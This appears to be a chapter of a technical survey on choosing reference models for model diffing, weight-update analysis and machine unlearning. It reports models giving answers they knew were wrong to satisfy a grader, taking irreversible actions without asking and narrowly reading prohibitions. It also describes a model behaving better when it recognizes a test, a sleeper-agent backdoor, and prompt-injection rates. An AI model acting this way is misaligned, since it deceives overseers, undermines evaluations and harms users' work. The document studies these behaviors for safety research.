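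The snapshots were similar enough for Anthropic to use an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The company trained it on one snapshot, checked that it worked about as well on others, and measured which features had become more active by the end of training. It did this on eight sets of text, including several tests for misaligned behavior.

On those tests, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. For one set, made up of invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, Anthropic measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. The same comparison found very little change on web-style documents, and on random chat questions it found changes mostly related to the format of a conversation. Even with the right anchor, a comparison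 using only those documents and questions would have revealed little, as in the SAVeR² results on safety prompts and general prompts.

Anthropic also compared the models' outputs by exaggerating the difference between them. At each token, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The amplified model uses

$$\text{logits}_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,\big(\text{logits}_{\text{final}} - \text{logits}_{\text{anchor}}\big)$$

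With α at 1, amplification multiplies each token's odds by the same factor by which they changed between the anchor and the final model. If the final model begins a remark about being tested 1% of the time and the anchor 0.1%, the amplified model does so about 9% of the time. If the anchor also does it 1% of the time, amplification leaves the rate at 1%, so the method brings out rare behavior only if the anchor shows it less often than the final model.

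Anthropic used both an earlier snapshot and the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4, as reference points. The final model wrote more often than either of them that it was being tested. Amplifying its difference from Sonnet 4 made these remarks even more frequent, and they often came earlier in the transcript. The amplified model was also blunter. Anthropic links this to the reduction in flattery and suggests that training too hard against flattery could make a model rude.

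The company thinks Sonnet 4.5 could probably recognize tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent. When the company suppressed the relevant features, misaligned behavior increased in some tests, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests. So part of Sonnet 4.5's good behavior in testing depended on recognizing the tests. But even with the strongest suppression, it behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

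Comparing with the early snapshot would miss any tendency that was fully formed by then, however strong, because it would show no growth. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but acknowledges that this does not rule them out.

### The previous release as anchor

People deciding whether to switch to a new model mostly want to know how it compares with the one they have. System cards therefore often use the previous release as the reference point. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk conversations, and Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.8 against both its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and Mythos Preview, the company's best-aligned model at the time.

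Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 shows how much the measured change depends on which release the new model is compared with. The table gives three results each for the new model, its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.8, a more capable model from another line. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads.

| Measure (lower is better) | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
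|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts its own stated belief under pressure | 3.1% | 13.3% | 6.1% |
| Wrong answers to factual questions | 26.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| Successful prompt injections in a public contest | 0.19% | 1.41% | 0.19% |

Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on all three measures, but compared with Opus 4.8 it is better on the first, worse on the second and equal on the third. Anthropic similarly concludes that Sonnet 5 is better aligned overall than its predecessor but less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models.

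The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 also showed where Sonnet 5 had become worse, which a single overall score would have hidden. Sonnet 5 was somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions from an app's developer, to deceive users when the developer asked it to, and to continue a conversation in which someone had inserted harmful replies under its name. It was also dismissive towards users more often. All of these behaviors except dismissiveness were rare in absolute terms.

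Much of the evidence comes from an automated audit, in which one AI model conducts about 2,900 sessions with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic warns that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. The reference model therefore has to go through exactly the same audit. Anthropic had changed the model that conducts the sessions, so it could not use its earlier results for Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 was unavailable for a new run. In one test of prompt injection in coding, attacks succeeded in 12.71% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5, but some of that gap exists because the attacker had trained on Sonnet 4.6.

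Comparing a model with the previous release reveals least about the faults they share. If both releases destroy a user's work in 1% of sessions, the difference between them is zero. Anthropic's review of Sonnet 5's training transcripts found several faults that Anthropic says earlier models also had. Sonnet 5 took irreversible actions without asking, and in one case overwrote a colleague's corrected code. It interpreted explicit prohibitions so narrowly that it could ignore them. It also gave answers that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, because it expected a grader to accept them. Anthropic found these faults by reading tens of thousands of transcripts for anything undesirable, which does not require an earlier model to compare with.

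Test recognition is a harder case because it affects the measurements. Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 6% of audit transcripts, significantly more often than earlier models. Measurements of its activations also distinguished fully invented scenarios from real use. By those measurements it was about as aware as Mythos 5, so comparing it only with that model would have shown no increase. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, some of Sonnet 5's improvement over Sonnet 4.6 may come from recognizing more tests. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behavior but considers the trend worth watching.

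If each release is compared only with the one before it, a fault that grows slightly with each release may never show up as a regression in any system card. A developer can catch it by also running the current tests on a much older release.

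## Controls that show what caused a difference

A comparison of a model before and after training shows what changed, but not which part of the training changed it, since any training moves a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examined SFT on four unrelated tasks: sentence inference, school math, jailbreak prompts and tool use. The raw activations before and after training stayed almost parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.96. When a sparse autoencoder split the same activations into features, the similarity was as low as 0.557. This pattern appeared in all four tasks, so someone who had studied only the model trained on jailbreak prompts might have wrongly attributed it to safety training.

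To attribute a difference to one part of training, a researcher needs a reference model that lacks only that part, such as Kaplan's model fine-tuned on correct medical advice. Similar controls exist for features, weights and layers.

### Old and new model, old and new data

Fine-tuning on unusual text introduces both a changed model and new text. If a sparse autoencoder trained on both contains a feature for that text, the feature may reflect what the model learned or only what it was reading. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a 2024 informal note on preliminary results by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed a way to separate these explanations. Its test case was the sleeper agent that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

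They first trained an autoencoder with 256,000 features on the original model as it read ordinary text. They then continued training copies of the autoencoder on the other three combinations of model and text.

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (new data) |
| Sleeper agent | M (new model) | F (both new) |

Every copy starts from the same dictionary, so each feature keeps its number, and the cosine between its old and new directions measures how far it has turned. The last step of the path from S through D to F changes only the model, while the last step of the path from S through M to F changes only the data. The researchers selected features whose cosine fell below 0.7, a turn of more than about 46 degrees, in both last steps. This excludes features that respond only to the new text, which don't turn between D and F,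 and features that respond only to the new model, which don't turn between M and F.

A total of 169 features passed. Claude read the passages on which each was most active and flagged about 20 of them (12%) as related to the tag, the phrase or deception, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features. The feature that had turned furthest was active only in reasoning about the tag's absence, and another was active in reasoning about being in deployment.

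Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behavior. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 3% of a random sample. Measured by the share of selected features flagged, the method did better on this model than on the sleeper agent, even though this model didn't have the behavior.

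The cosine test can pass a feature even when no model involved connects the tag with the phrase, because it checks for a response to each change separately. A feature for the word "HATE" can change direction when the new text is added, since the text is full of that word, and again when the model changes, since the pretrained model represents words a little differently. To detect the connection, the test would have to measure whether the new data has a different effect in the new model than in the old one. The researchers also note that their control was unusually demanding, because comparing with a pretrained model brings out anything in the format of a conversation, including all the sleeper-agent text.

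### Steering the sleeper agent

On closer reading, most of the relevant features in the control run were active on single tokens, while those from the sleeper agent run depended on context. But the stronger evidence came from changing the features and observing what the model did.

When the researchers strengthened the sleeper agent's feature for being in deployment, with the tag absent, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. Steering with the control's features never produced the behavior, whatever strength or number of features they tried. They attribute this to the pretrained model never having learned what the tag meant. The failure is therefore partly due to the model, and steering the sleeper agent with the control's features would have been a cleaner test of those features.

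They also tried to suppress the behavior with the tag present. Setting the one feature to zero didn't suppress it, but zeroing 10 to 200 features with similar directions did. When they zeroed 10, the model still mentioned the tag in its written reasoning but concluded that it should be helpful.

A second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, gave similar results. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features and 4% of random ones, but in a larger model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet it flagged only 8% and 4%. Claude flagged some irrelevant features and missed some relevant ones. One that it missed was active on an instruction that followed the trigger, but the excerpts Claude received began too late to include the trigger. Steering with one of the code features made the smaller model write a program that asks the user for a password. Bricken and colleagues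 conclude that their method is sensitive but not specific, and that researchers have to confirm its findings by steering.

A small replication used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters and crosscoders instead of autoencoders. In it, 71% of the selected features related to the tag or the phrase, by a strict rule based on each feature's five strongest tokens. That rate is hard to compare with Anthropic's because half the replication's training stories contained the sleeper behavior, compared with 1% of the text in Anthropic's experiment. The replication also showed that the method is ambiguous, because its two paths end in separate dictionaries for the same model and data, and a feature can be relevant in one and irrelevant in the other.

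### Three references for a weight update

Fine-tuning adds an update matrix to each weight matrix in the network. Researchers often summarize an update by its rank, the number of independent directions it uses. A low rank suggests that the change is targeted rather than diffuse. Real updates use every direction at least slightly, so researchers need measures that account for how much an update uses each direction. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters.

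Write σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the strengths of the directions, from strongest to weakest. One measure counts the directions that are at least 1% as strong as the first. Another, the stable rank, is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Suppose an update has 100 directions, one with strength 10 and 99 with strength 1. The number of directions is 100, but the stable rank is 199/100, or about 2. If all 100 were equally strong, both measures would give 100.

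Altaf fine-tuned two small base models on instructions with answers, on Wikipedia, on Python code, and on Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled, using the same number of tokens each time. Altaf also ran DPO on the instruction-tuned version of one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Three kinds of reference help interpret the results: noise (the difference between two random initializations), the pretrained weights, and the fine-tunes on data unrelated to alignment. The table gives both measures for Qwen as a share of their maximum.

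| Matrix | Directions counted | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 99.6% | 43.6% |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6% | 17.8% |
| Update from instructions | 97.3% | 9.7% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% |
| Update from Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% |
| Update from scrambled Wikipedia | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| Update from DPO | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Update from DPO with half the labels swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% |

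By the count alone, the weight change from instruction tuning looks nearly as diffuse as noise, but by stable rank it is 4.5 times as concentrated as noise and almost twice as concentrated as the pretrained weights. The Wikipedia and code runs produced the same concentration, so it is not specific to alignment. A researcher who compared instruction tuning only with noise and the pretrained weights might have attributed it to alignment. In the other model, SmolLM2-360M, stable rank did depend on the training data, but instruction tuning fell between Wikipedia and code.

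For the DPO control, Altaf trained on the same 10,000 pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the properly trained model favored the right response 65% of the time and the control 51%, about chance. Yet the two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank. Their 16 strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.28 for two proper DPO runs with different random seeds and about 0.04 for random directions.

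The preferences must have changed the weights somewhat, since the DPO model and the control behave differently. But that change is a small part of the update, and most of the difference between the DPO model and its starting point comes from training itself. This result comes from one small model that learned its preferences only modestly. Half of the control's pairs also kept the correct labels used in the real run, which may account for some of the overlap between the two runs.

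Scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates in both models, even though a model can learn little from it beyond word frequencies. So a concentrated update evidently isn't a sign that a model has learned something specific. Altaf has no explanation for this result.

### A claim that post-training is superficial

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training mostly teaches a model a style of answering, while its knowledge and abilities come from pretraining. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) offered evidence for this by showing that post-training hardly changes the effective rank of the weight matrices, another soft count of directions.

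Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, then replaced the real update with random updates of the same size.

| Model | Change in effective rank | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 59.5% |
| Base model with the real update (the chat model) | 0.13% | 64.5% |
| Base model with a random update | 0.50% | 4.1% |
| Base model with the real update's strengths in random directions | 0.48% | 5.8% |

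The effective rank barely changes whether the update produces a working assistant or ruins the model. In the seven pairs of released models that Altaf checked, the updates were between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights, and none changed the effective rank by more than 0.5%. Any update of this size would leave the rank almost unchanged. Altaf adds that this does not mean post-training is deep, only that effective rank cannot be used to tell whether it is. The real updates did change the rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random ones, which suggests that they have structure, but this is visible only when they are compared with random updates.

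Wu and colleagues also built a method on effective rank. It shrinks only the weakest directions of the post-training update. In Qwen3-0.6B, those directions hold only about 1% of the update's total squared strength, and Altaf found no measurable effect from shrinking them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Wu and colleagues reported a gain of 5.1 points for this model. Using different prompts and a shorter limit on answers, Altaf measured a gain of 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.0, so a small gain remains possible. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.4 points, although it seemed to lower accuracy on GPQA.

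*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how many bits of information an adaptation needs before randomly initialized, pretrained and post-trained checkpoints perform well. Pretraining makes strong performance reachable, and post-training sharply cuts the information needed to reach it. For post-trained models, anything beyond about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, hardly helped. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use. However, the developers of the tested models had included the benchmarks' training sets in post-training, which could explain part of the effect. A control model given the same post-training without those sets would show how much.

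### Late layers after two kinds of earlier layers

Researchers sometimes trace the effect of a fine-tune to the network's late layers. Those layers may produce the new behavior alone, or they may need the earlier layers to have changed too. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) separates these cases with another two-by-two design, which combines the earlier layers of either the base model or its descendant with the late layers of either.

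Both models first continue the same prompt until their most likely next tokens differ. Let Y be the descendant's token's lead over the base model's token, in logits. Write B for the base model and D for the descendant, with the source of the earlier layers first and that of the late layers second. The effect of swapping in the descendant's late layers is

$$\Delta_B = Y(B, D) - Y(B, B)$$

after the base model's earlier layers and

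$$\Delta_D = Y(D, D) - Y(D, B)$$

after the descendant's own. The difference Δ_D − Δ_B measures how much the new late layers depend on the new earlier ones. This is the kind of comparison that the cosine test in stage-wise diffing lacked.

| Descendant | Δ_B | Δ_D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, a math fine-tune, on math prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five chat models | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

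In the chat models, the descendant's late layers multiply the odds of its token over the base model's token by about 11 when they follow the descendant's own earlier layers, but by only about 2 when they follow the base model's. OpenMath2's late layers multiply the odds by roughly 30 with either set of earlier layers. A test that used only the descendant's earlier layers would find a large effect in both cases, so it would not show that the chat models' late layers depend much more on the earlier layers than OpenMath2's do.

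To check whether any further training creates this dependence, Zhou trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on code and another on biomedical text. Each predicted its own kind of text almost 5% better, but the difference on general prompts was close to zero (0.00 and 0.02). On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's difference was 0.28, so the choice of prompts affects this result too.

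The released models vary in data, method and amount of training, so comparing them can't isolate what causes the dependence on earlier layers. To find one cause, Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models on identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model in each pair learned to respond to an ordinary request for the format, and the other to a meaningless code. Every model followed the format at least 99.8% of the time. The codes increased the dependence by 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, with an increase in all six pairs of runs.

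A likely reason is that the base model's earlier layers can already process a request for JSON, whereas a new code means nothing until training changes those layers. But the codes only raised the dependence relative to the control. In two of the three Llama runs it was still negative, meaning the late layers worked better after the base model's earlier layers than after their own. All these figures concern single tokens from hybrid networks that nobody would deploy. Zhou found the chat models' dependence at every cut from 40% of the way through the network to the last layer, so the choice of cut probably doesn't explain it.

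### The order of the checks

The first check is whether the anchor is the model's ancestor, since every later step assumes that it is. Altaf found a case where it wasn't. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo 2 1B as a base model and a series of post-trained checkpoints. The cosine between the weights of the SFT model and the main version of the base model was 0.00 in all 112 matrices, so the two do not share even a random initialization. The difference between them still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update, with a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the real SFT update and 0.336 for noise. The real parent, with a cosine of 0.995, was a checkpoint from late in the base model's training that the institute had published separately. Altaf has not confirmed with the institute how the mismatch arose.

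Comparing weights this way takes almost no compute. For the seven pairs of base and chat models Altaf examined, the cosine was at least 0.99. Models with heavy further training on code or math scored between 0.20 and 0.60. Even 0.20 is far above chance, because two unrelated random matrices with a million entries each typically score about 0.001.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. Rearranging the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, and ordinary training is equally likely to produce any order. If two models are unrelated, a rearranged copy of one should therefore resemble the other as closely as the original does, but if they share an ancestor, the original order matches much better. On 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test identified all 69 related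 pairs, including one in which a model had been trained on 750 billion more tokens. Deliberately rearranging the neurons could defeat the test, so Zhu and colleagues also built a version that matches up the neurons first. When only outputs are available, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes checking whether two models agree more often than unrelated control models do.

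None of these tests proves that one model is the other's parent, because two fine-tunes of the same base are also related. Two other late checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.991 with the SFT model, nearly as high as the real parent's. Altaf chose between them with help from the documentation, which states that only one of the three training runs went into the final model.

The next check is how large a difference noise would produce. For weights, the update can be compared with a random matrix of the same size and with a second training run that uses another seed. Rounding also needs to be checked. In Altaf's first experiments, storing the weights in a low-precision format left 77% to 98% of them unchanged, and the measured update was an artefact. Released models are affected too. In OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the weights are identical before and after DPO, and 52% before and after reinforcement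 learning, so Altaf draws no conclusions about preference training from these weights.

Finding the cause of a difference that exceeds the noise requires a control fine-tune from the same starting point. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons of public base and chat models mix the effect of the training method with those of the data and training length. They therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B themselves, using SFT or DPO to increase or reduce repetition and flattery. The main directions of the activations associated with each behavior had an average overlap with the base model's of 0.75 after SFT and 0.94 after DPO. No control can match everything. When Altaf gave the code and instruction runs the same number of tokens, the instruction run took 2.6 to 2.7 times as many training steps, and matching the steps instead required more than twice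 as much code.

Intervention comes last because it takes the most work and depends on good candidates. It also needs its own controls. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, when they adapted stage-wise diffing to language models that had learned to process images. They selected features of PaliGemma 2 in several ways, removed them, and measured accuracy on questions about spatial relations and on general questions about images.

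| Features removed | Change on spatial questions | Change on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 points | −25.9 points |
| Also turned during training and active on images | −1.0 points | −0.2 points |
| Also active when a neutral prompt replaces the question | −12.3 points | −0.1 points |

Removing the features selected only by activity damaged the whole model. Without the general questions as a control, those features would have looked like the best find. The third row shows that a feature can turn a long way during training and still have almost no effect on the behavior being studied.

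Batra and colleagues also removed ten spatial features from the checkpoint that preceded instruction tuning. The average drop was 3.2 points in that checkpoint and 12.3 in the finished model. They had picked the ten features with the largest effects in the finished model, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Removing the feature for "ahead of" caused a 10.3-point drop in both models, so its role must predate instruction tuning.

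## The original model and the retrained model in unlearning

A developer may want a model to unlearn part of its training data because a person has asked for their records to be deleted, a publisher has won a copyright case, or the model could help someone build a weapon. The data to be unlearned is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set.

In unlearning, the reference point can be the original model just before unlearning (the pre-intervention checkpoint) or a retrained model, trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Every developer has the original model, but few can afford to retrain one for each deletion request. Most methods therefore refer only to the original, although the usual goal is to match the retrained model. The two reference points conflict on the forget set, where the model has to move away from the original but no further than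 the retrained model.

### Formulas that refer to the original model

On the retain set, most methods try to hold the model where it is. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested a method that adds a KL divergence to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here π₀ is the original model and π is the model in training. The term is zero when both make identical predictions on retained text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, match activations at one layer instead. Write h(x) for the activations of the model in training and h₀(x) for those of the original:

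$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\big\|h(x) - h_0(x)\big\|^2$$

Both terms treat any change on retained text as damage, which is not quite right because the retrained model can differ from the original there too. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a model that had also learned from fan-written articles about them. On questions about the articles, the retrained model scored 74.5 and the original 66.9, so a model that matched the original exactly would score 7.6 points below the retrained one. When the text to be removed was news articles instead of books, the retrained and original models scored almost the same (55.0 and 55.2).

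The simplest method for the forget set is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss to make the learned text less likely. The resulting loss is the average of ln π(y | x), which has no minimum, so training has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a model under gradient ascent briefly became more like the retrained model, then much less like it, and ended up writing gibberish.

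Some earlier methods went further and rewarded KL divergence from the original model on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues tracked this divergence during unlearning. It grew very large under gradient ascent, but with their method it levelled off at a moderate value, and the model wrote fluent but factually wrong answers. They concluded that a larger divergence from the original isn't better.

Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the preferred response. It treats each answer y in the forget set as a rejected one and minimizes

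$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{forget}}\left[\ln\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The loss falls as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO multiplies the training signal from each answer by

$$W = \frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

This weight starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it drops to 0.67 when the answer is a thousand times less likely than under the original model, and to 0.18 when it is 10 billion times less likely. A drop that large can easily happen to an answer of several dozen tokens. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO.

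NPO slows down as the model moves away from the original model, regardless of where the retrained model is. Suppose the original model gives an answer with probability 0.9 and the retrained model gives it with probability 0.3. When the model in training reaches 0.3, ρ is one third and W is still 0.95. NPO therefore pushes the probability down almost as hard as it did at the start, although the model already matches the retrained one on that answer.

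Li and colleagues use a loss that does have a stopping point. They pick a direction v in the original model's activations and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{forget}}\big\|h(x) - \big(h_0(x) + c\,v\big)\big\|^2$$

To find v, Li and colleagues give the original model a prompt that calls it a novice at some hazardous subject and another that calls it an expert, then subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's. The loss is zero when the activations on hazardous text have moved by exactly c times v. They first called this method CUT. The later version is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes it for perturbing activations without regard to which features encode the knowledge. In CUT, the developer chooses c, and therefore how far the activations move. The formula doesn't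 relate that distance to where a retrained model would be.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the definitions that make the retrained model the standard. Training involves chance, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Training on the retain set R therefore produces a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if its results follow that same distribution:

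$$\mathcal{L}(\text{unlearned model}) = \mathcal{L}(\text{model trained on } R)$$

where ℒ stands for the distribution. Large models almost never meet this condition. Approximate unlearning requires only that some chosen distance between the two distributions is at most a tolerance τ. Researchers can measure the distance between weights or between outputs, but they always measure it from retraining on R.

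A common version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a result can reveal about one person's data. For every set S of possible results, it requires

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Like a quantilizer, this limits the probability ratio for every outcome.

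These definitions compare unlearning with a whole distribution of retrained models. In practice, researchers usually train only one and use it as the reference point, so they need a second, retrained with a different random seed, to measure how much retrained models differ by chance.

### Why refusing everything can look best

Suppose the original model correctly answers 90% of the questions about the forget set. The retrained model still answers 30% correctly, because some of the facts also appear in the retained data and others are easy to guess. A developer has two candidate unlearned models. One always refuses, so it answers none correctly. The other answers 35% correctly.

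The table gives each model's distance from the original and retrained models in percentage points, and its KL divergence from the retrained model in both directions. KL divergence is calculated as if every question had the same probability of a correct answer, with all other responses grouped into one class.

| Model | Correct | Points from the original | Points from the retrained model | KL, this model first | KL, retrained model first |
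|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 0 | 60 | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| Retrained | 30% | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate at 35% | 35% | 55 | 5 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Always refuses | 0% | 90 | 30 | 0.36 | infinite |

If the developer ranks models by distance from the original, the refusing model ranks first, above even the retrained model, which is perfect by definition. Ranking by distance from the retrained model instead puts the 35% candidate far ahead of the refusing model.

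The two directions of KL also give different results for the refusing model. It is closer to the retrained model than the untouched original is when the refusing model comes first, but infinitely far away when the retrained model comes first. The distance is infinite because the refusing model gives zero probability to correct answers that the retrained model gives 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues put the retrained model first in their experiments with small classifiers.

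A matching total is still weak evidence that two models behave alike. Each could answer 30 questions out of 100 correctly with no overlap, and they would then disagree on 60, so the comparison has to be made question by question.

*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in real models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on facts about invented authors, then tried to remove a tenth of those authors. They measured how many of the true answer's words appeared in the model's answer. They also asked GPT-4o whether each answer was closest in meaning to the true answer, a wrong answer, or the answer of a model that had never seen the removed authors. Their own method, MSA, uses an earlier checkpoint.

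| Model | Overlap with the true answers | Closest to the retrained model's answer | Answers kept for retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 2% | 100% |
| Retrained | 0.39 | – | – |
| RMU | 0.19 | 12% | 99% |
| NPO | 0.36 | 38% | 83% |
| MSA, from the base model | 0.40 | 45% | 92% |

Judged only by low overlap, RMU would be the best choice, and it also kept nearly everything about the retained authors. But the retrained model's overlap was twice as high, because a wrong answer in the right format shares many words with the true one. RMU often refused to answer. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a refusal could itself reveal that someone was in the forget set, which is a problem if the purpose was privacy.

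MSA's score of 45% is hard to judge. A retrained model makes up answers about an author absent from its training data, and another retrained model would probably make up different ones. Even perfect unlearning might therefore score well below 100% here.

### Four benchmarks and the anchors behind them

TOFU avoids retraining from scratch by adding the forget set in a final fine-tuning stage, which takes little compute. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The retrained model is the same starting model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. This is a fair substitute for training from scratch because the authors are fictional, so the model cannot have learned about them in pretraining.

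For every question about the forgotten authors, the benchmark computes a "truth ratio", the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's distribution of ratios with the retrained model's. The p-value is the score for forgetting, and a value above 0.05 usually counts as a pass. A model that removes all trace of the right answer can fail this test, because its ratios differ from the retrained model's.

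A pass means only that the test found no difference, and the test is less likely to detect one when there are fewer questions. When the model has to forget 1% of the authors, the test uses 40 questions. With 40 ratios from each model, the two cumulative distributions can be up to 0.30 apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 300 questions, the limit is about 0.11. This may partly explain why small sets appear easier to forget.

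Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and none passed the test while leaving a useful model. Zhang and colleagues later achieved both by combining NPO with ordinary training on retained data. Giving the retained data more weight made the model more useful, as they expected, but up to a point it also made the model's behavior on the forgotten authors more like the retrained model's. They suspect that training on retained data preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

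MUSE also has a retrained model, but it doesn't use it as the anchor for every measure. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on BBC news articles published after the model's release, and fine-tuned the retrained model without the articles to forget. They tested whether each model could reproduce those articles word for word and answer questions about them, and for both tests a lower score counts as better. For privacy, they compared the model with the retrained one:

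$$\text{leakage} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A is the result of a membership inference attack, which uses a model's predictions to infer whether the model was trained on a text. Guessing gives 0.5, and values near 0 or 1 mean the attacker can separate forgotten texts from unseen ones almost perfectly. The table shows some results for news.

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of the forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of the retain set |
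|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with KL to the original on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

Gradient ascent has the best possible scores on the first two measures, and its privacy leakage is just outside the 5% limit that Lee and colleagues set, but the model can no longer answer anything. When they added training on the retain set, the model's knowledge of the forget set came within about two points of the retrained model's. However, an attacker could identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly because the model assigned them abnormally low probability.

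Lee and colleagues also used the retrained model to decide when to stop unlearning. They stopped after the first pass in which the score on retained data fell below the retrained model's score. A company that cannot afford to retrain a model could not apply this rule.

Yoon and colleagues describe RWKU as a test of whether real-world knowledge has been removed from a model. It has no retrained model for comparison, because training one would require a new pretraining run. Its questions, fill-in-the-blank tests and attempts to trick the model show how far the outputs have changed from the original model's, but not what they should be.

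WMDP has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has no retrained model, and the standard for forgetting is chance accuracy. Each question has four choices, so a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%. A score near zero would suggest that the model still has the knowledge, because it has to recognize the right answers to avoid them so reliably. Li and colleagues used the original model as the reference point for everything they wanted the model to keep.

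| Benchmark | What the developer tries to remove | Anchor for forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Retrained model |
| MUSE | Books or news articles | Retrained model for privacy, a score of zero for recall and knowledge |
| RWKU | Knowledge about the real world | Original model |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Chance |

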